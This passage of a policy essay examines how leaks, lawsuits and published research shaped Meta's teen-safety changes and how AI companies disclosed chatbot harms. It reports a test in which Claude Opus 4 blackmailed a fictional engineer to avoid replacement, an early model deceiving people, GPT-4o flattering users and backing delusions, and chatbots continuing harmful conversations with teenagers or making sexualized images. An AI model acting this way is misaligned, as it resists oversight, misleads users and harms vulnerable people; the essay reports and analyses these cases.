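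In each case, somebody at Meta had thought of the change years before the company accepted an obligation to make it. This makes it hard to believe that Meta simply lacked the information or technical ability to act.

Still, a proposal from Meta's staff could be mistaken. Daisy's tests found no change in users' overall well-being, so hiding likes may do less for teenagers than the proposal's long history suggests. Zuckerberg raised a reasonable question when he objected that he had seen no data on harm from the filters, but that was a poor reason to end a temporary ban before getting an answer. The settlement's strictest terms, the two-hour limit and the night block, go well beyond any of these four proposals.

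### Meta's account and its critics

Meta describes the settlement as a partnership with the attorneys general that builds on Teen Accounts. It mainly argues that restrictions on one company's apps won't work by themselves, because teenagers will move to another company's. According to News From The States, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules, and its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said changes were needed across social media to have an impact.

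The argument about teenagers switching apps is plausible. If someone reaches the limit on Instagram and spends the next hour on TikTok, the settlement has done little to reduce their total screen time. But the argument is also convenient for Meta, which would lose fewer users and less advertising if its rivals had to impose limits too. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, agreed that the industry needed a common standard and told Bansal and Hendrix that it was "worth asking why it took a courtroom to get Meta there."

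Critics mostly object that the settlement does not change the feed. Josh Golin, executive director of Fairplay, wanted Meta to turn off recommendation algorithms by default. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, said the terms don't disrupt personalization, which she called the main driver of Meta's business. The critics are right that teenagers will see a personalized feed unless they or their parents choose otherwise, and few people change such settings. This is also consistent with how Meta treated the feed after the leak.

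A trial might not have given advocacy groups what they wanted, because the states' remaining claims about unfair design did not cover the feed. Clay Calvert points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups. In this one, the states obtained default limits they might not have won from a jury.

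Jain also says that the settlement relies too heavily on parents. That is a good objection to the feed and autoplay controls, because few families use Instagram's parental supervision, so most parents are unlikely to require an unpersonalized feed. But low use of supervision should make the two-hour limit stronger, because the limit stays in place until a parent lifts it.

Teenagers may find it easiest to get around the limits by opening an account with an adult's birth date, so most of the other terms depend on the age checks. Béjar, who criticized much of the settlement, thought this part was "reasonably good" because it includes goals, measurement and independent testing (ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026)). The goals address, in part, how often Meta mistakes minors for adults. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, expects the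 settlement to test how well age-checking technology works.

Béjar's larger complaint is that Meta can still define what counts as harm. He compared the daily limit to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes. The comparison assumes that what teenagers see on Instagram is harmful in any amount, which the research in the Facebook Files couldn't establish. His point about measurement is stronger. Meta has promised to regularly evaluate how often teenagers have harmful experiences, but the public may never see the results. Jeff Allen, co-founder of the Integrity Institute, a group for people who work on platform safety, noted that states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents would have no better way to check Meta's claims about Instagram than they had when Meta published the 90% figure for Take a Break.

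Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, went furthest in his criticism. In a discussion the day after the announcement, he called the settlement a "Trojan horse" that could lead the country to let the industry regulate itself (Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). He worried that nobody would monitor Meta's internal data and that the terms would make it harder for new kinds of social media to compete. Lawrence said he had spent only an hour with the agreement, and he seems to have been wrong about the data, since the auditor can examine it. But much of his concern still applies because the auditor's findings are confidential. Only a few officials will see them, and everyone else will have to trust those officials to act.

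The settlement may not protect Meta from many further lawsuits, because it does not resolve the claims of individuals and school districts. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said Meta was trying to "stop the bleeding" from those cases and predicted that the attempt would fail.

### Did the leak cause the settlement?

One could credit Haugen with the settlement by arguing that the states would not have investigated Meta without her leak, that they obtained its documents only because of that investigation, and that Meta would not have settled without those documents.

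The leak very probably explains why the investigation began in November 2021. The attorneys general announced the investigation two months after the Journal's story and cited the reports about Meta's internal research. But in May 2021, 44 attorneys general had already asked Facebook to abandon Instagram Kids, citing outside research on social media and children's well-being. A group of states also announced an investigation of TikTok in March 2022, and more than a dozen attorneys general sued it in 2024, though nobody had leaked a comparable set of TikTok documents. The Meta investigation may have inspired the TikTok one, which weakens the comparison, but the TikTok case still suggests that the states would eventually have investigated Meta without the leak, perhaps a year or two later.

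The states' power to demand documents came from state law and did not depend on Haugen. But her leak revealed what kinds of research existed, which made it easier to ask for the right files and harder for Meta to produce an incomplete set unnoticed. A later investigation without that guidance might have found much less.

Much of the best evidence at trial can't have come from Haugen's leak. Béjar's email to Zuckerberg, Volichenko's count of Take a Break users and Fogu's slide all date from after she left Facebook in May 2021. The filter emails are older, but the states obtained those themselves. New Mexico's case could even more clearly have gone ahead without Haugen, because its decoy accounts gave the state evidence that no employee had to supply.

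But the leak also led Meta to create some of the evidence against it, such as executives' answers to Congress in 2021 and the flattering retention figure for Take a Break. If the research had stayed secret, Meta would have had less reason to make these reassuring statements, and the states would have had fewer to call misleading. Haugen's documents may have been more valuable for the public statements they prompted from Meta than for what they proved about teenagers.

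Meta had more immediate reasons to settle. It had lost two jury trials that March. A New Mexico judge had ordered changes to its products less than three weeks before the settlement, and the Oakland trial could have produced two more months of damaging testimony. James Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also credited pending legislation in California. If Meta had won in New Mexico and Los Angeles, the same leaked documents would have put much less pressure on it to settle.

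The leak probably led to earlier and stronger lawsuits, but it was not enough to produce the settlement, and it may not have been necessary. The legal route around Section 230 had opened before the Journal published anything, and courts could force Meta to hand over its files. Without Haugen, the states could plausibly have reached a similar settlement a few years later. They could also have reached a weaker one, since Meta would have had fewer public statements to defend and the states would have known less about what to look for.

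## Whether exposure makes companies study harm less

The lawsuits against Meta drew heavily on surveys, slides and emails that its own staff had written. A company that had never studied its effect on teenagers would have had much less to hand over. That suggests an uncomfortable argument against disclosing harms:

1. A written finding that a product causes harm can bring lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity once outsiders see it.
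2. Executives who have watched this happen will limit what their staff study, write down or share.
3. A company that knows less about a harm is worse at preventing it.
4. Disclosure can therefore make products less safe.

Soon after the Facebook Files appeared, Matt Perault, who had left Facebook's policy team in 2019, predicted in ProMarket that Facebook would study fewer controversial subjects, show the results to fewer employees and avoid hiring critics, and that its rivals would follow. His research center took money from Facebook and he advised technology companies, but his predictions are specific enough to check. His historical comparison is less convincing. He wrote that the Pentagon was unlikely ever to repeat a study like the Pentagon Papers, its leaked internal history of the Vietnam War, but the US Army published a long and critical history of its own war in Iraq in 2019.

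Meta's settlement of up to $18 billion makes the first premise hard to dispute. The third is weaker, because Facebook's staff often understood a harm and proposed a remedy that executives rejected. Perault replies that research is useful even when executives decide against acting on it, because it quantifies the consequences of doing nothing. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

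### The emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. Hiding positive posts reduced people's use of positive words by only about one word in a thousand.

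The public reaction was much larger. Many users were furious that Facebook had tried to change their moods without asking, and the journal added a note of concern about consent. In October 2014 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, admitted the company had been unprepared for the response and announced training for researchers and an internal panel to review sensitive studies.

Facebook kept publishing on controversial subjects, though an executive could reasonably have concluded that publishing was the mistake, since the company constantly runs unpublished tests of changes to its feed and these rarely cause an outcry. In 2015 three of its researchers reported in *Science* on how the feed affected users' exposure to opposing political views. Facebook also kept studying harm internally, as the research Haugen leaked shows. The panel may have blocked useful studies, or just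 badly designed ones, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, designed an experiment code-named Project Mercury. The best account of it is in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing Meta and other platforms. Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and compare them with people who carried on as normal. The survey firm Nielsen would help run the experiment, combining questionnaires with records of what people did on the apps and on their phones. Because the people asked to stop were chosen at random, the experiment could test cause and effect, which the Instagram surveys in the Facebook Files could not.

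In a Meta pilot, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a slide from September 2020. Meta then halted the project.

*Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the method flawed. In posts quoted by Legal Reader, he said the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects, and that it could not. Someone who already believes Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. Drug trials deal with this by giving the comparison group a dummy pill, but there is no equivalent for quitting Facebook.

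Participants' expectations may have influenced the results, which is a serious objection to nearly every study of people who quit social media. But it is a better reason to redesign the experiment than to abandon it. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected and checked whether only those who expected to benefit improved. Some people at Meta also doubted the official explanation. Nick Clegg asked whether the whole effect could really be attributed to media coverage, and a researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

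In December 2020, senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if greater use by teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and Facebook said no. The pilot and Facebook's other research together make that answer look evasive, though the pilot doesn't prove it false because it wasn't specifically about teenage girls.

Mercury is hard to use as evidence that exposure makes companies study harm less. Meta stopped it a year before the Facebook Files, so that leak can't have been the reason. Staff were already thinking about leaks, but one employee saw the risk as a reason to publish, the opposite of the lesson Perault feared. The employee asked whether Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it didn't publish bad results and they leaked.

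Part of what Mercury was meant to find out was published anyway. In 2020 Meta began a separate project with outside academics on that year's US election, and agreed that it could not restrict the findings, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). In a paper from that project, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared participants who deactivated Facebook for six weeks with those who did so for only one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations. The effect is small and in the same direction as Mercury's, and expectations could still explain some of it.

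The same project produced results that suited Meta better. Academics replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones and found no perceptible effect on political polarization, the Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2023. Meta had spent $20 million on the project and supplied nearly all the data the academics requested. Clegg then presented the first papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms did little to polarize people, but some of the researchers strongly disagreed with that description.

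Michael Wagner, the professor who observed Meta's 2020 US election research partnership for the public, judged the work rigorous but called it "independence by permission" (Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). Once Meta had agreed to the terms, it couldn't suppress the findings, but it had no obligation to agree to such terms again.

### What changed after 2021

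The clearest evidence for the second premise is an email Mark Zuckerberg sent to senior executives on September 15, 2021, the day after the Journal's story on Instagram and teenagers. He wrote that recent events had made him consider changing Meta's approach to research on social issues. The email became public in New Mexico's lawsuit, and The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes it. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," he wrote, adding that this had worked surprisingly well for Apple. He also thought YouTube deliberately avoided looking into these issues.

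Zuckerberg raised the possibility that Meta should do less safety research, but he also wrote that the company deserved praise for studying these problems, so 9to5Mac's headline, *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*, slightly overstates his position. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, replied that continuing the research was the responsible thing to do, but suggested limiting it to areas where Meta could already see a clear correlation between its products and a problem. A company that followed this rule would rarely discover a new harm. Another executive, Guy Rosen, drew up options ranging from centralizing the sensitive teams to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when necessary. The executives recommended centralizing, the mildest option.

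Jason Sattizahn describes much more interference than that. He worked at Meta for six years, most recently studying virtual reality, and testified alongside Cayce Savage in September 2025. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he told senators that lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. They told him how to word his reports, barred him from analyzing data in certain ways, and said some studies were too risky to run because of what Meta would learn from them. He wrote that after Haugen's disclosures, lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published inside Meta. By his account, when one of his studies linked virtual reality to emotional and psychological harm, a lawyer told him to delete the survey questions about emotion and well-being, while agreeing that this was ridiculous.

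Meta denied that its lawyers edit results and disputed that they could approve or reject projects, according to the senator's question to Sattizahn. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022 (TechCrunch's *Meta suppressed children’s safety research, four whistleblowers claim*). Sattizahn replied that he and the other whistleblowers had done many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions he was describing. The number of studies can't settle the dispute, which is about the questions they left out.

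Meta and Sattizahn also disagree about whether privacy law required the company to delete a record. Researchers had heard in an interview that someone had sexually propositioned a boy under 13 in Meta's virtual reality. Meta said the law requires it to delete information collected from children that young without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn said the law didn't apply because the researchers had neither interviewed the boy nor recorded anything that identified him, and his mother had consented. Nobody outside Meta can now check the record, but Sattizahn and five colleagues gave Congress thousands of pages of other documents, which makes their account considerably stronger than one person's recollection.

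Perault's broadest prediction was wrong, because Meta kept studying sensitive subjects. The school districts' brief describes a 2022 survey of more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, a 2023 study that followed 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, and a 2023 survey of 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries. Nearly 40% of the teenagers in the 12-country survey said they used Instagram without paying much attention to what they were doing.

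He was closer to the truth about secrecy. The school-year study went ahead only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute over it. One employee disliked its acronym, MYST, because a cute name would make the study sound more interesting if it leaked. According to the brief, Meta published neither that study nor the 12-country survey. In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal, because the leak had shown how outsiders could misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

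But Facebook was withholding unflattering results well before Haugen's disclosures. A 2018 survey of 20,000 American users found that 3.1% had severe "problematic use", meaning a loss of control that damaged things like sleep or relationships, and another 55% had a mild form. Facebook published the 3.1% as an upper bound. A larger international survey in 2019 used revised questions and put problematic use at 12.5%, a figure the company never released.

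Facebook's response to the leak may also have discouraged its researchers. When the company released the Instagram slides with notes that played down the findings, one of the researchers complained that it was "absolutely throwing us under the bus". Researchers who expect that treatment have a good reason to choose a safer subject next time, even if no lawyer intervenes.

Despite this loss, the public also gained from exposure. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* describes a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that became public through whistleblowers or lawsuits. Its compilers believe social media harms teenagers and chose the studies with that in mind. Still, if Meta was never going to publish most of this work, the public lost little from its exposure and learned a great deal. The loss fell mainly on Meta's own safety staff, who needed honest results to argue for changes.

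### Outsiders lose access

A company can also respond to embarrassment by making its products harder for outsiders to study. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021, citing users' privacy and its 2019 order from the Federal Trade Commission. Within days, an FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the order did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The Markup planned to continue its own volunteer panel, according to CJR's *Facebook shuts down research blames user privacy rules*.

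CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook had owned since 2016, let journalists and academics see which public posts were getting the most reactions, comments and shares. In 2020 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose used it to publish daily lists of the top-performing links, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Facebook objected, correctly, that engagement is a poor guide to how many people see a post. Its executives argued about how much data to release. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts, but Meta did not open it to commercial newsrooms.

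The argument that exposure discourages research on harm applies better to companies shutting out outsiders than to companies cutting internal research. Meta would lose information it might need if it stopped its own studies, but it can shut out outsiders to avoid scrutiny and still keep that information.

### Twitter's published studies

Twitter is close to a counterexample to the claim that exposure makes companies study harm less. In September 2020, users noticed that its software for cropping photo previews seemed to favor white faces. Twitter tested the software on pairs of faces and published the results in May 2021. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes the method. The software favored white people over Black people by four percentage points relative to equal treatment, and women over men by eight. Twitter had already begun showing most photos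 uncropped on phones. Rumman Chowdhury, who led its machine-learning ethics team, concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. Twitter then released the code and offered prizes to anyone who found further biases.

In October 2021, while the Facebook Files were still in the news, Twitter published a study of its own ranking algorithm. Since 2016, it had kept about 1% of users on a feed without algorithmic ranking so its researchers could measure how ranking affected everyone else. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) reported that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Twitter said it didn't know why and needed to investigate further. It made no known change to the ranking in response.

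Twitter lost almost nothing by showing photographs uncropped, whereas ranking was central to its business, and the different outcomes match what happened at Facebook. But Twitter did publish both studies, because its managers at the time wanted to. That changed when Elon Musk took over in 2022 and laid off nearly all of Chowdhury's team within about a week.

### Rules that could protect research

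One reply to the argument is to require every company to test for certain harms and publish the results. This would answer Zuckerberg's complaint about Apple, since a company could no longer gain an advantage by not studying harm. But companies would still choose the questions, and Sattizahn's account of the deleted survey items suggests they might avoid ones likely to reveal harm. They could also report the results so vaguely that readers learn little. Meta's settlement requires it to evaluate teenagers' harmful experiences, but the public may not see the results.

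Giving outsiders access to the data would help with this. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. How much access helps depends heavily on its terms. Meta announced a voluntary program for research on Instagram and well-being in January 2024, two days before Zuckerberg appeared at a Senate hearing. Sattizahn points out that Meta could turn down requests for data and withheld the content of posts, so a researcher might learn how long a teenager spent on Instagram but not what they saw there. He thinks only a government mandate would overcome Meta's resistance.

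Another response is to protect research from being used against the company that conducts it. American hospitals already have a version of this under a 2005 law. The reports they send to specialized patient-safety organizations generally can't be used in lawsuits, so staff can describe errors candidly. Patients who sue can still get the original medical records. A similar rule for technology companies would reduce the legal risk of honest research, but it would also give company lawyers a strong reason to send the most damaging studies through the protected channel. Such a rule could have hidden Volichenko's count of Take a Break users from the states.

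Protecting outside researchers from lawsuits and account bans carries less of this risk. Someone would still have to decide which researchers are acting in good faith, which isn't always easy. Aleksandr Kogan, for example, was a university researcher when he passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica.

Courts could also hold companies liable for harms they should have discovered. The US children's privacy law, by contrast, applies to a general-audience service only if it has actual knowledge that a user is under 13, which gives the service a reason not to find out. Liability for failing to look would remove that incentive, but it would also encourage companies to buy cheap studies designed to find nothing. It would probably work best where a reliable test already exists. After *Gender Shades*, for example, no seller of facial-analysis software could plausibly claim not to know how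 to check for racial disparities.

Mandatory testing looks like the most promising of these, provided that someone other than the company sets the questions.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies disclose far more about the failings of their own products than social media companies ever have. They do this mostly in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests and known risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test in which the model learned that a fictional engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, it tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. The result made headlines worldwide. A month later, Anthropic published a larger study, which found similar behavior in models from several companies.

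The bad publicity didn't stop Anthropic from studying harm, probably in part because its findings were less damaging to the company than Meta's were. The engineer was fictional, so nobody could sue over the harm, and a warning about a powerful model also advertises its power. Research on how chatbots affect users' mental health is much closer to what Meta studied and carries more legal risk.

Safety testing has sometimes changed companies' release plans. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so often. Anthropic released a later version that did better in Anthropic's own tests, and added protections against weapons-related misuse because it couldn't rule out the need for them. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and released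 it the following month. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

In all these cases, the company acted on what it knew before the public saw the full results. System cards usually appear on the day of release, which is too late for outsiders to influence the release. They are therefore good evidence that internal testing can change a product, but not that publishing the results does.

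Publication is no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. It also forbids materially false statements about those risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies ways to check their claims. The paper adds that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The EU's AI Act also requires tests of the most capable models, though companies report much of the detail to regulators rather than the public.

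SB 53 reduces the advantage of staying silent, but only for a narrow set of harms. It defines catastrophic risk as the danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A finding that a chatbot makes many teenagers slightly lonelier would fall outside that definition. Developers still choose most of their own tests.

The known cases of AI companies softening or withholding research mostly involve subjects that such laws don't reach. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She objected and lost her job, though Google said she had resigned. That December, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) that the company had added a review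 for papers on sensitive topics. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had become more reluctant to publish work that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. Google would want to avoid helping competitors even if no AI company had ever suffered a leak.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint in December 2025, when WIRED reported that the company had grown hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms and that at least two employees had left partly for that reason. OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded its economic research. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over how they handled sensitive information, which raised related fears about whether employees could disagree openly. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to publish a study of job losses, however large the losses.

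## Disclosures about chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a harmful update to ChatGPT three days after finishing its release. Instagram took three years after the Facebook Files to turn on break reminders for teenagers by default. Chatbot companies seem to respond faster than social media companies, but their quickest responses were often partial fixes or optional tools. Most of the stronger changes took between five months and a year.

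### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. Users soon reported extreme flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of why an update made its chatbot flatter users. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well on automated tests, and the few users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert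 testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

By Sunday the problem was obvious, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. Users' complaints very probably caused the withdrawal, since the company's own tests had favored release. Withdrawing the model was also easy, because OpenAI had an older version ready and many users found the new one irritating.

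OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block future launches. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that, for free users, flattery was 69% less common than with GPT-4o. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and no outside body could require the company to keep testing.

OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days after users who had grown attached to it protested. User pressure had earlier led the company to withdraw a flattering update in three days, but critics still considered GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

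### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On August 14, 2025, Reuters revealed a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Because its staff had written these rules down, Meta could not blame its training methods for them. The company confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about romantic conversations with children erroneous, and said it had deleted them after Reuters asked about them.

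On August 29, 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with them. It also temporarily limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters altogether while it built a new version with parental controls.

The leak clearly caused the deletion, but other events may have contributed to the later changes. A senator opened an investigation the day after the story ran. On August 25, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and 11 other companies, citing the leaked rules, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The January pause came shortly before New Mexico's trial against Meta.

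An earlier disclosure had less effect. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would have sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. Meta restricted some of these conversations, but its chatbot rulebook still allowed romantic ones four months later.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

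OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. ChatGPT could have done this and still continued a dangerous conversation.

On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could fail in long conversations and promised parental controls. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also described cases in which its software had underestimated how serious a message was. A week later, the company announced a 120-day plan. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the plan included switching to more careful models when users showed acute distress. The parental controls arrived 34 days after the suit, on September 29. Parents who linked their account to a teenager's could set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive alerts about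 serious distress.

OpenAI had already planned some of this work. On August 4 it had introduced break reminders and said it was improving how ChatGPT detected distress. But it first promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued, so the lawsuit probably explains at least their timing. A Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing at which Adam's father testified added pressure in September.

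The controls did nothing for teenagers whose parents hadn't linked an account. A Washington Post columnist got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account.

### OpenAI's count of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of a mental health crisis. Social media companies had rarely released anything comparable. Facebook, for example, never released the figure for problematic use from its 2019 survey.

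For *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI worked with clinicians to define the signs and then looked for them in real conversations. The last column below multiplies OpenAI's percentages by the 800 million weekly users that Dataconomy reported.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people a week |
|---|---|---|---|
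| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. OpenAI also warned that its software produces false alarms, which matter a lot when the condition is rare. If 10 in every 10,000 users were planning suicide, and the software caught all of them but wrongly flagged five others, the estimate would be 0.15% instead of 0.10%. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI did not publish how often either error occurred.

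OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of unsatisfactory responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI itself defined "satisfactory", and it did not publish the starting rate, so readers can't tell how many bad responses remained. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. On deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated test rated 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 77%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that error rates on such tests don't represent normal use.

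News reports quickly converted the percentages to "more than a million people" a week. Steven Adler, who once led product safety work at OpenAI, argued in The New York Times that the company should publish such data regularly, because a single set of figures can't show whether the problem is getting better or worse.

The estimates are less useful for proving that ChatGPT caused harm, because many users were already in distress when they opened it. That may be why Florida left the estimates out of the factual allegations in its 2026 lawsuit, which relies on individual conversations and outside studies. The estimates could still help a plaintiff argue that OpenAI knew how many vulnerable people were using its product.

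### Character.AI stops open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, went further than OpenAI. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Character.AI responded with the usual smaller measures: a helpline notice, a separate model for teenagers, and weekly activity reports for parents.

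On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, though they could still use the app to make stories and videos. The company said that news reports and regulators' questions had influenced the decision, which companies seldom acknowledge. More families had sued the company that September, and researchers with the campaign group ParentsTogether Action had logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of chats using child accounts. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

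This was much more drastic than any change Instagram made voluntarily. The company could also afford it, since by its own account minors made up less than 10% of its users. There is no public data on how many teenagers stayed by claiming to be adults or moved to another chatbot. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

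### Grok's images of real people

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, so no leak was needed to expose the problem.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and didn't establish how many were made by altering real photographs without consent.

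X first limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, who could still use them for abuse. On January 14 it said it would stop everyone from using Grok on X to put real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had opened its investigation. California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day, and the European Commission opened one on January 26.

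Reuters reporters then tested the new limits by giving Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues, often with a warning that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of the first 55 requests. X had stopped many of the public posts, but users could still easily generate the images. Regulators in Britain and the European Union can penalize X for illegal images, but months later Ofcom was still not satisfied with how X handled illegal posts.

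### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's strongest change for young people came almost a year after the Raine lawsuit. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced on August 18 that ChatGPT would automatically apply protections to anyone who gave an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimated to be under 18. The protections include break reminders and limits on sensitive content, and ChatGPT is not supposed to encourage emotional dependence.

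Common Sense Media's research arm had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised. But it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have, and some protections had worsened since the launch. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

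The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI told NPR that linked accounts take several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still triggered no alerts. Accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did trigger them, but a parent would reasonably expect an alert the first time.

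Repeating the prompts gives better evidence than a single test, but it can't separate the effect of the teen mode from that of any other change OpenAI made to ChatGPT that summer. Running the prompts on adult accounts at the same times would have helped. The institute receives money from some companies whose products it evaluates, though it says they have no control over its findings.

### The states sue OpenAI

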